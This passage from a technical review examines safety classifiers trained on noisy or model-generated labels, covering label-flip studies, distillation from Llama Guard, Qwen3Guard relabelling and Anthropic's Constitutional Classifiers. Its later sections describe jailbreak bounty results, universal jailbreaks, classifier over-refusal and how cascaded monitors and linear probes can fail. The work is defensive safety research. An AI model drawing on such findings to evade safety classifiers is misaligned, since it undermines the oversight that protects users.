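| Average loss per 10% | 0.81 | 1.55 |

LeanGuard lost only 2.5 points when almost a third of its training labels were flipped. T5 lost nearly twice as much, but the two models differ in size, pretraining and design, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. It also doesn't show that LeanGuard tolerates errors better than a reasoning guard. The developers point out that LeanGuard still matches GuardReasoner with 10% of its labels flipped, but GuardReasoner was trained on unflipped labels.

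LeanGuard's curve comes from a single random seed. If each score varies between runs as much as the score without flips does, the slope is uncertain by about 0.12, which would put the true loss between 0.6 and 1.0 points per 10%. But the variation may be larger with noisy labels. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) trained an older encoder on film reviews five times at each noise level. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points with 20% of labels flipped and 2.8 points with 40%.

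### Why the loss is so small

If label flips are equally likely in both classes, the student's threshold stays at one half, as the earlier formula showed, so with unlimited data the flips wouldn't change its verdicts. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) confirms that this holds for ordinary cross-entropy when fewer than half of the labels flip.

Label flips make the pattern harder to learn from limited data. If 20% of labels flip, clearly harmful prompts are labeled "harmful" 80% of the time and clearly harmless ones 20% of the time. This gap shrinks from 100 percentage points to 60, so the student needs more examples to detect it. In information theory, a label that flips with probability *e* carries at most (1 − 2*e*)² as much information as a clean one, which is 36% for *e* = 0.2 and 16% for *e* = 0.3.

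LeanGuard tolerated the flipped labels because it had more data than it needed. Training it on a quarter of the examples with no added flips lowered its score only slightly, to 81.43, about the same as training it on all the examples with 20% of the labels flipped.

The loss is likely to be larger with a small dataset. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a model built on the same encoder to route and prioritise support messages, using only 2,818 training examples. Flipping 10% of the labels made no detectable difference, but flipping 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and 40% by 8.7. These results also come from single runs, and they use a different task and measure.

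### Errors already in the labels

The labels aren't clean even in the row with no added flips. About two-thirds of GuardReasoner's training examples come from the WildGuard dataset, much of which GPT-4 helped to label. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared 500 of GPT-4's labels with the majority vote of human annotators. The two agreed on 92% of labels for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and only 82% for harmful replies. Some of the disagreement may come from borderline cases on which people also differ. In BeaverTails, another dataset in GuardReasoner's training data, human annotators agreed with one another on 81.68% of safety labels, according to *CourtGuard* (2026).

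The percentages in the table differ from the total error rates if some labels were already wrong. With 10% wrong at the start, flipping 30% of all labels at random would leave 34% wrong rather than 40%, because some flips would correct existing mistakes.

More importantly, GPT-4's mistakes probably follow patterns, and every version of the training data started from the same labels. OpenAI's test on science questions showed that adding random flips to labels doesn't stop a student from learning the structured errors already in them. LeanGuard may have learned some of GPT-4's mistakes in all four runs, and the noise curve would look the same whether or not it did.

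### When random flips do more damage

Random label errors have hurt other language models much more than LeanGuard, even on simple two-way tasks. The table shows their accuracy at judging whether a review is positive.

| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, stopped early | 93.98% | 92.13% | 85.88% |
| BERT, trained until its loss levelled off | 94.03% | 86.34% | 65.05% |
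| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.03% | 86.43% | 64.62% |
| GPT-2 | 91.33% | 90.72% | 75.51% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 94.41% | 90.71% | 57.72% |
| Llama 2 7B | 94.12% | 91.62% | 85.13% |

The two BERT rows, from Zhu and colleagues, differ only in when training stopped. A model that memorises its training labels also reproduces the flipped ones. If it copied the label of the most similar training example, it would be right about 80% of the time with 20% of labels flipped, and 60% with 40% flipped. BERT's accuracy fell much of the way to those figures when it trained for too long. Early stopping prevented most of the damage. At moderate noise levels, noisy validation labels were good enough to choose the stopping point because the flips were random. Weak labels were a poor guide to when to stop in OpenAI's experiments, where the errors followed a pattern.

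The Llama 3.1 figures come from *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025). They are so close to the overtrained BERT's that memorisation is a likely cause there too. The last three rows come from *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) and are only a rough guide, since Llama 2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped (95.12%) than with none.

Two of these studies also compared random errors with structured ones at the same rate. With 20% of labels wrong, Llama 3.1's accuracy was 83.85% when the errors depended on the text, 2.6 points lower than with random flips. Khan and Misri found a larger difference. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when they replaced 20% of the labels at random, and by 7.4 points when they used the wrong option that their models most often confused with the right one. But a message in their task could have up to twelve possible labels, so random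 errors were spread over many wrong options. A harmful-or-harmless label has only one wrong option, so a guard model's label errors can be structured only by which examples are mislabelled, and LeanGuard's developers didn't vary that.

Zhu and colleagues also tested unintentional label errors. They trained BERT on news headlines in Yorùbá, a West African language, that had been labeled by topic using keyword lists. A third of the labels were wrong, and BERT's accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 74.5% when it trained on correct labels. On English news, flipping 40% of labels at random lowered its accuracy by only two points. The English dataset was 80 times as large, which must explain part of the difference. However, BERT's training loss also separated right labels from wrong ones much less clearly on the Yorùbá headlines, which suggests that it was learning the keyword lists' mistakes along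 with the correct labels.

### Regularisers tested without added noise

LeanGuard's developers tried three changes to its training, all on the original labels:

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Standard, average of three runs | 82.90 |
| Label smoothing | 82.88 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 81.83 |
| Longer schedule | 83.37 |

Label smoothing made no difference, as expected in theory for a measure that depends only on verdicts. It may not help with flipped labels either. In Zhu and colleagues' test on film reviews with 20% of labels flipped, BERT's accuracy was 92.13% with and without label smoothing.

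Generalised cross-entropy lowered the score by about a point. When most labels are right, many of the labels it discounts belong to difficult examples that the student still needs to learn. It might make up for this when more labels are wrong. To match standard training, its score could drop from its level without flips by at most about 0.3 points with 20% of labels flipped, or about 1.3 points with 30% flipped. The second target looks achievable, but nobody has tested either on this model.

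The longer schedule gives the model more time to fit its labels, so it isn't a regulariser. It gained about half a point here, but longer training also did the most damage to BERT once labels were flipped. A developer who picked the setting that scored best on the original labels would get the one most likely to fail on noisy labels.

### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

The developers also compared LeanGuard with the reasoning guard, again without added noise, after raising each model's threshold until it flagged only 1% of harmless items. LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful items, and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. On 100,000 items of which 1% are harmful, each would raise 990 false alarms. LeanGuard would catch 448 harmful items and the reasoning guard 101, so their precision would be 31% and 9%, respectively.

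Their F1 scores differ by less than a point and so don't reveal this. F1 measures a classifier at one threshold, usually one half, whatever the false-positive rate is there. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that rate for a larger Llama model trained on GuardReasoner's data. With reasoning, the model caught 76.9% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, that gives a respectable-looking F1 of about 0.80, but in a real service it would mean flagging about one harmless message in seven.

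Raising the threshold didn't fix the reasoning model's problem. At a 1% false-positive rate, its recall was 13.8%, compared with 40.0% when the model gave its verdict directly. This comparison used the same base model and data, so it is better evidence than LeanGuard's that the reasoning itself causes the problem.

Chegini and colleagues traced the cause to how confident the model becomes in its verdict as it reasons. In one example, it gave a safe prompt a 9% probability of harm at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. Most final scores were close to 0 or 1, including those of the false alarms, so a threshold high enough to exclude the false alarms also excluded most of the real harm. Without reasoning, the model was less accurate overall, but its mistakes tended to have middling scores, so a higher threshold could exclude them.

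Recall at such a strict setting is hard to measure precisely. One of the benchmarks in Chegini and colleagues' study has only 359 prompts, so 1% of its harmless prompts is at most three, and a single unusual harmless prompt can change the threshold a lot. This imprecision is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those between 44.8% and 10.1% and between 40.0% and 13.8%.

Neither study measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate after flipping labels, and LeanGuard's noise curve is a poor guide to it. In theory, random flips don't change the student's ranking of items by harmfulness, but they compress its scores, into the range from 0.3 to 0.7 when 30% of labels flip. Small errors in the scores then matter more, and just a few harmless items with unusually high scores can push the threshold above the scores of many harmful items. Recall at that false-positive rate could therefore fall by much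 more than the 2.5 points that LeanGuard lost in F1.

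## Safety classifiers trained on another model's labels

LeanGuard's developers chose how to corrupt the labels, but when another model supplies the labels, the errors depend on that model's training, its prompt and the policy it applies. Few researchers have used a weak model as the teacher for a safety task, and it is far more common for a small guard model to learn from a larger one.

### Weak teachers on safety tasks

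Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) ran the closest direct test in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*. For safety, they used GPT-2 small as the teacher and GPT-2 medium as the student, with 6,421 unsafe prompts from two public collections and 5,047 safe ones, many written by ChatGPT. For toxicity, GPT-1 taught GPT-2 to continue passages from the web, and Perspective, an automatic scoring service, rated how toxic the continuations were.

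| | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score, one teacher | 72.5% | 75.0% | 86.3% | 0.18 |
| Safety score, several teachers voting | 73.1% | 75.4% | 86.3% | 0.17 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.63 |

The student beat its teacher each time, but on safety it closed less than a fifth of the gap. Voting made the student slightly more accurate and still lowered PGR, because it helped the teacher more. (For toxicity, the paper prints a PGR of 0.373, but its own formula gives 0.63.)

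These results provide little evidence about guard models, because the toxicity test, and apparently the safety test too, judged what the models wrote. Ye and colleagues describe the safety score as accuracy at identifying unsafe prompts, yet their examples are written replies. When asked how to build a website that automatically plays adult videos, the ceiling model refused, while the teacher and the student both replied with unrelated remarks about gratitude. Refusing a bad request is a different skill from labelling someone else's text. The safe prompts were also easy, such as a request to describe the cultural significance of music festivals, so the test had few of the borderline cases that are hard for real guard models.

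In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to pick the less harmful of two replies, a preference task like the harmlessness experiments described earlier. A given student became more accurate when a larger teacher labelled its data. They also proved that a student that closely imitates its teacher must have a similar calibration error, which is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A developer who sets a guard's threshold by its probabilities would therefore carry over the teacher's overconfidence.

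There seems to be no published experiment in which a weak safety classifier labels data for a stronger one.

### Llama Guard 3 as a teacher

Choi and colleagues note that the main classifier of HarmBench, a widely used safety test, is a student of a larger model. It is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on GPT-4's annotations. *HarmAug* (2024) aimed to compress a large guard with as little loss of accuracy as possible. *X-Guard* (2025) describes one such compressed student, a 435-million-parameter model that learned from Llama Guard 3 8B, partly on harmful instructions obtained by jailbreaking other language models.

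*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) illustrates the usual loss in performance. It used the same 8-billion-parameter teacher to train a compressed student with 1.1 billion parameters. In English, the student's F1 was 0.904, compared with 0.939 for the teacher, and it wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless items, compared with 4.0%. Training on the teacher's probabilities still raised the student's F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning on an internal test.

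Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough account of such training in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They wanted a safety classifier that runs on a CPU without a graphics card. They used Llama Guard 3 8B to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets as safe or as belonging to one of seven categories of harm, which took roughly eight hours. They then trained six kinds of student model on the labels, from a simple word-frequency model to a language model with half a billion parameters.

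The test set has 6,361 items that the teacher did not label. Scores on the clean reference set and the adversarial set are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the seven categories, so a model must assign the correct harm category to do well.

| Model | Parameters | F1, clean reference set | F1, adversarial set | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% |
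| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% |
| Word-frequency student | – | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% |
| TextCNN student | 4 million | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8% |

The Qwen2.5 student, the only one that generates text, matches its teacher on adversarial prompts within the margin of error but does worse on the clean set. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues most emphasise the student's lower false-positive rate, but the difference comes from only a few prompts. The student raised 23 false alarms on 600 harmless prompts and the teacher raised 29, and the 95% intervals overlap widely (2.3% to 5.3% for the student, 3.2% to 6.5% for the teacher). The teacher, a Llama Guard model, had a false-positive rate of 6.8% in the trial that the team used to choose it, so the rate may also depend on how one runs the model. The harmless test prompts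 came from the same datasets as some of the training prompts, which probably favours the students. There is much better evidence that the student raises fewer false alarms than the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which flagged 11.5% of the harmless prompts.

Every model did badly on harmful advice, with an F1 of about 0.20 and a recall of about 14% over the whole test set. The team blames the definition of the category, since models of very different sizes and designs all failed on it. That may be right, but the students all learned from one teacher, Llama Guard, whose nearest category covers only specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice. The test also counts other kinds of harmful advice, and a student of any size could hardly learn this wider category from labels that left it out.

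### Why rebalancing mattered most

About two-thirds of the training prompts were safe, and only about 1,300 were labelled as self-harm. To compensate, the team gave each category's positive examples extra weight in the loss. The weight was the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12, which gives about 8.6 for self-harm.

Let *q* be the probability that the teacher would put a given prompt in the category. With weight *w* on the positive labels, the loss is smallest when the student's output is

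*wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

which exceeds one half when *q* is above 1/(1 + *w*). With a weight of 8.6, the student flags a prompt as self-harm once it sees a 10% chance that the teacher would. Without the weight, it waits for 50%, and for a rare category few prompts ever get there.

The team tested each part of its recipe on TextCNN, the neural student that needs the least compute, with one random seed. Without rebalancing, the F1 for self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196, and macro-F1 on the clean set fell from 0.422 to 0.251. The share of harmful prompts the student flagged fell from 48.7% to 26.0%, and the share of harmless prompts it flagged fell from 16.7% to 9.0%.

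Both rates fell together, which suggests that the student had mainly become more reluctant to flag anything. Signal detection theory offers a way to check. It treats the scores of harmless and harmful prompts as two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, measures how well the classifier tells the two apart at any threshold:

separation = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

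where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. TextCNN's separation was 0.93 with rebalancing and 0.70 without. Had only the threshold moved, recall would have dropped to about 34%, so a change of threshold can account for nearly two-thirds of the loss. A developer might therefore recover much of it by lowering the thresholds after training. The team kept every threshold at 0.5 and did not try this. Its development set contained no harmless prompts, so tuning on it would have pushed the thresholds down without revealing the cost in false alarms.

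Correcting the teacher's known mistakes made far less difference. Llama Guard often missed personal data in a collection that contained nothing else, and it marked some prompts safe in two collections of deliberate attacks. The team overrode these labels, which affected less than 3% of the training set for the deployable model. Macro-F1 on the clean set was 0.021 higher without the overrides, a difference the team attributes to noise.

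### Test labels that come from the teacher

If Llama Guard had also labelled the test set, the scores would have measured agreement with Llama Guard. On the items da Cruz Filho and colleagues used, Llama Guard, the teacher, catches 4,241 of 5,761 harmful prompts and raises 29 false alarms. Scored against its labels, an exact copy of the teacher would have an F1 of 1, while a perfect classifier would have an F1 of only about 0.85. Each teacher mistake a student corrected would count against the student, so no student could appear better than its teacher.

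The same problem can make a student look too good compared with other models. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, describe a commercial guard trained on text labels that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had revised. Gemini changed 20.9% of the labels, nearly always from harmful to harmless, and the developers checked samples of its work. It reviewed 48,218 texts, the same number as in the training and test sets combined, so the test labels reflect its judgement too. The developers excluded Gemini from their comparison because it had been the teacher. But their guard had still learned Gemini's view of what counts as a violation, unlike competitors such as WildGuard and GPT-4.1. On prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions), the guard's F1 for violations was 96.6, against 87.0 for WildGuard and 79.6 for GPT-4.1, but some of that lead may come from agreement with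 Gemini.

Independent labels can also be wrong. Da Cruz Filho's team mapped each public benchmark's categories to the team's own seven and did not check the result against human judgement. A poor mapping could favour whichever model classifies content in a similar way, though no student was trained to reproduce that mapping.

### Relabelling the data for Qwen3Guard

The developers of Qwen3Guard used models to clean up labels that people and other models had already produced. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, their dataset of 1.19 million examples had two remaining problems: noisy labels and too little disputed content.

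The team found the disputed content by deliberately changing the mix of safe and unsafe training examples. Doubling the share of safe examples had made a model more permissive, so it reclassified some borderline items as safe. The team therefore split the data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the other half, so no model judged an item it had trained on. The team marked an item "controversial" if the two models disagreed about it. (The report is inconsistent about which of the two models is stricter, but the method uses only their disagreement.)

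To reduce noise in the labels, the team split the data again, trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on each half, and used it to improve the labels of the other half. The finished guard can run in a strict mode, which treats controversial items as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats them as safe. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter guard's average F1 over seven English tests of prompts and seven of replies.

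| | Before relabelling | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, strict | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| Prompts, loose | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Replies, strict | 83.1 | 83.6 |
| Replies, loose | 81.1 | 81.8 |

The gains are small, and the report gives no margin of error. In strict mode, the entire gain on prompts comes from ToxicChat, where F1 rose by 3.3 points, since the changes on the other six tests add up to zero. The Qwen Team attributes the improvement to the removal of noisy annotations, which is plausible for scattered mistakes. But a mistake that appears throughout both halves of the data would survive, because a model that learned it from one half would agree with the same wrong labels in the other.

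In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) later used a similar idea at Ant Group. A large model, GLM-5.1, relabelled public safety data. When its label differed from the original, it judged the item three more times. Experts reviewed changes that all three verdicts supported, and items with split verdicts became "borderline". Borderline items make up 5.5% of the final 811,897 examples. The developers did not train a guard on the original labels for comparison, so the benefit of the relabelling is unknown.

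### What guard models get wrong

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested guards and general-purpose language models on the same items from seven public benchmarks, using about 200 items from each, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. The guards' results exclude the benchmark on everyday ethics because guards aren't built to judge it.

| Model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
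|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| Six general-purpose models, average | 18.2% | 32.9% |

WildGuard and Aegis each trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks, which flatters them somewhat.

Llama Guard 3 errs mostly by missing harm. If its misses were random, the threshold formula implies that a student with plenty of data would flag an item only when the chance of harm exceeded about 74%. ShieldGemma misses slightly more than half of the harmful items, so if its misses were random too, its student would flag nothing. But they aren't random. ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm, and it misses most of the harms in BeaverTails, a benchmark with fourteen types. Its student would probably learn to flag the types the policy covers and ignore the rest.

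Hu also gives an example of hateful text without a slur, a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. OLMo-2-7B let it through, while Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it. All three are general-purpose models, so the example doesn't show that guards make this mistake, but developers often use such models to label training data. The statement comes from the ToxiGen benchmark, where OLMo missed 72% of the harmful statements and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, flagged 94% of the harmless statements, including one about how hard it was to come out to one's parents. A classifier trained on OLMo's labels would tend to miss politely worded hate, while one trained on Llama's would tend to flag people for mentioning that they belong to a minority.

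Swapping the answer letters in a question can change whether a model flags too much or too little. The models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to let it pass. With these letters, Gemma wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless prompts from the WildGuard benchmark and missed 12% of the harmful ones. When Hu swapped the letters, Gemma wrongly flagged 6% and missed 30%. A developer who asks a language model for labels should try both versions on a sample first, because the choice may decide whether the student becomes too strict or too lenient.

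Discarding a teacher's least confident labels helps more with some teachers than with others. For Gemma, discarding the less confident half of its labels cut the error rate from 17.3% to 8.4%. For OLMo, the rate fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because OLMo gave many of its wrong labels high confidence.

### Telling a better student from a different one

A student that scores higher than its teacher may really make fewer errors. Or it may be no better than the teacher at telling harmful text from harmless text, but flag more or less readily in a way that suits the test. The test may also follow a policy closer to the student's than to the teacher's.

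The Llama Guard study allows a check on the threshold, because it reports how many prompts each model blocked, whatever the category:

| | Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | Qwen2.5 student | DistilBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 73.6% | 70.8% | 77.1% |
| False-positive rate | 4.8% | 3.8% | 10.3% |
| Accuracy on the test set | 75.6% | 73.2% | 78.3% |
| Precision if 1% of traffic is harmful | 13% | 16% | 7% |
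| Separation | 2.29 | 2.32 | 2.01 |

DistilBERT separates harmful from harmless prompts less well than its teacher, even though its test accuracy is almost three points higher. Nine-tenths of the test items are harmful, so models that flag a lot score well, and one that flagged everything would be 91% accurate. On traffic that is 1% harmful, the share of DistilBERT's flags that are correct would be only about half the teacher's.

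The Qwen2.5 student has lower accuracy than its teacher but fewer false alarms. Its separation is practically the same, so the simplest explanation is that its threshold is slightly higher. The 0.03 difference in separation is not meaningful, because the measure depends on the bell-curve assumption and, here, on only a few dozen false alarms. Equal separation is a good result for a model one-sixteenth the size of its teacher, but it is not evidence that the student corrected the teacher's mistakes.

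A shifted threshold may also explain why the student in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* had a higher F1 than its teacher in Italian, 0.897 against 0.873. The student wrongly flagged 11.1% of harmless Italian items, compared with 3.8% for the teacher. In the other eight languages, the student had the lower F1.

Differences in policy can be just as large. In the Qwen Team's tests, WildGuard 7B had an F1 of 89.4 on prompts from the Aegis dataset and 72.1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. ShieldGemma 9B did worse on Aegis, at 70.3, but better on OpenAI's dataset, at 82.1. Aegis counts more borderline prompts as unsafe than OpenAI's dataset does. A student trained on ShieldGemma's labels that turned out stricter than ShieldGemma could therefore score higher than it on Aegis and lower on OpenAI's dataset without being better or worse overall.

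Qwen3Guard's two modes show the effect within a single model. After relabelling, the 4-billion-parameter guard scored 90.8 on Aegis in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode, while on OpenAI's dataset it scored 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose mode. The Qwen Team's headline average of 89.3 on English prompts uses the better mode for each test. In either mode alone, the average is about 86, below the 87.0 of an older guard, PolyGuard. A customer who knows which policy applies can reasonably choose a mode, but the team used the test results to choose.

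A comparison can also understate a competitor's score. Liu and colleagues say they used each rival's best setting on each benchmark, but they list Qwen3Guard 4B at 0.684 on OpenAI's dataset, which is close to its score in the strict setting. Its score in the loose setting was 0.807, higher than DT-Guard's 0.790.

No single threshold can reconcile policies that differ on whole subjects. *Shieldstral* (2026) points out that material suited to a tool for cybersecurity researchers could do serious harm on a mental health platform. If the teacher's and student's labels differ mainly on borderline items across all categories, the two models probably have different thresholds. Differences concentrated in one category are more likely to come from a difference in policy or from one model's poor accuracy in that category.

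A developer can test for a threshold effect by adjusting both models until they flag the same share of harmless items and comparing their recall. To rule out a difference in policy, people would have to apply the guard's written policy to a sample of the items on which teacher and student disagree, without seeing which model gave which verdict. Ye and colleagues report only overall accuracy for their safety task, so their student's gain of 2.5 points could be a real improvement or a change in how readily it flags prompts as unsafe.

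## Constitutional Classifiers and labels derived from written rules

Llama Guard and the other teachers described so far label existing texts. Anthropic's developers instead choose the label first and have a language model write a text to match. The company calls the resulting safety classifiers Constitutional Classifiers. They check conversations with its assistant, Claude, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

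### From rules to training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method, which has four steps:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that the classifier should block or allow. The published example, on chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals and allows explanations of school chemistry.
2. A language model writes requests for each category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Anthropic uses a model trained only to be helpful, since one trained to avoid harm would refuse much of this work. Another model removes any refusals that still occur.
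3. Language models and other software vary the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them or imitating the style of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Each variant keeps the label of its original.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes a language model on all of these texts, along with harmless requests collected from contractors.

The first system had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The reply classifier gave a score at every token, so it could stop a reply partway through.

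"Harmless" has a narrow meaning here. In the chemical weapons example, requests for help with a fake ID or a computer virus count as harmless because they are outside the subject. Sharma and colleagues got the best results when the student was a model that had only been pretrained. A version already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless did worse, probably because its existing idea of harm conflicted with the rules. In OpenAI's experiments, prior knowledge helped students correct their teachers, but here it seems to have made the student less likely to learn the correct labels.

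### How the labels can be wrong

The label records which rule the generator was told to follow, but the text it writes may not follow that rule. Even a model trained only to be helpful sometimes refuses or goes off topic, and Sharma and colleagues found that such texts can make the classifier worse. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a similar error in translations made by Astroware, which also built its guard from written rules. A model refused to translate a text and wrote its refusal in Swahili. A filter that looked for English phrases missed the refusal, which entered the data labeled "harmless".

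The generator may also write examples that are too mild. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that a model told only to write "unsafe" examples follows its own training instead of the policy, and often produces harmless text. A classifier trained on that text learns to refuse too much. Sharma and colleagues had the opposite problem with a program that invented new attacks. Its supposedly harmless requests were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the labels noisier, so the team left the program's data out of its chemical weapons classifier. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) recommends treating all labels on generated examples as unreliable until someone has cleaned them.

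A vague rule causes errors even if the generator follows it. Anthropic's published constitution lists information on how to access chemical laboratories as harmful and "accessing a college laboratory" as harmless. A student's question about getting into the college chemistry laboratory fits both descriptions, so its label depends on which one the generator was using.

The generator's style can also reveal the class, so the classifier can learn a misleading cue even when every label is correct, as in the earlier example of slurs. Astroware at first translated only its harmful examples. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Astroware then translated both harmful and harmless examples. It also paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary,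 so that only the intent differed.

Anthropic's harmless rules may help for the same reason. Sharma and colleagues report that including examples written from those rules improves robustness by over 40%, compared with using only a fixed pool of harmless text. They attribute this to the classifier learning more precisely where the boundary lies. Style could also be part of the explanation, because without those examples the generator's style would be a better clue to harm.

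### Robustness, refusals and cost

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none got answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable.

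The team then wrote more rules for harmless content, generated more data and reset the thresholds. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, the improved classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computing needed by 23.7% and refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They did much worse on harmless questions close to the forbidden subject, wrongly flagging 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very difficult science test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues attribute them more to the classifiers' limited ability than to the method.

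Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. The company's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and that one entry succeeded with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes the successor system. Its classifiers read each reply together with the prompt. A linear probe, explained below, screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The table compares this system with earlier designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

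| Design | Compute, relative to the first design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

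Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% more compute and that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that fall can't be due to the new design, because the old design, as rebuilt for this comparison, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

The final system also has the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery. At the first design's rate, its 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 discoveries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had eight discoveries in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the first design's rate, which is better evidence that reading prompt and reply together helps. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for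 the design with two classifiers in sequence.

### Linear probes as safety classifiers

Anthropic's linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations of the model it protects and converts it into a probability of harm. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

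Anthropic had measured this saving in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on about 70,000 generated prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They compared the classifiers at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

Their best lightweight method retrained only the last layer of the protected model. It slightly outperformed a separate classifier that would add about 25% to the computation needed to run that model. The retrained layer adds about 4.25% in the study's illustration, though the real figure depends on confidential details of the model. A linear probe that took a moving average of its scores from token to token added about 0.1%, and its performance fell between those of separate classifiers that add 2% and 9%. The test prompts came from attackers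 who had targeted other classifiers, so the results don't show how well a probe would withstand attacks aimed at it.

These methods combine a strong representation with a small number of trainable weights, which limits how many label errors they can fit. A linear classifier with *d* weights can typically fit any set of labels on about *d* examples, so a probe that reads 4,096 activations couldn't memorise scattered errors among 70,000 examples. But a probe on all 46 layers of the model in the cost example would have about 188,000 weights, enough in principle to memorise every label, so it would need further regularisation. In the 2025 study, all the probes had a penalty on large weights.

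A small number of weights gives much less protection against structured errors. A large model's activations contain information about language, topic and style, so a probe could easily learn to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. A linear student copies any part of the teacher's error that its features can express, as the identity for inherited errors showed. EleutherAI's disappointing results with probes trained on weak labels are another reason not to rely on low capacity alone.

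The 2025 study offers some indirect evidence on this question. Classifiers with one retrained layer fitted new generated examples much worse than fully trained classifiers that performed equally well on the real test. Cunningham and colleagues think that starting from a larger model helped the partly retrained classifiers generalise in a way that fit to generated data doesn't measure. The poor fit could also be a good sign, because a classifier that ignored the generator's mistakes and habits would fit its data less well.

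But retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers showed no clear trend in detection, and training the whole model gave slightly better results. If extra capacity had led the classifiers to copy harmful errors, retraining more layers should have made detection worse. The good performance is therefore more likely due to the strong representation than to the small number of trainable weights.

### One label for every token

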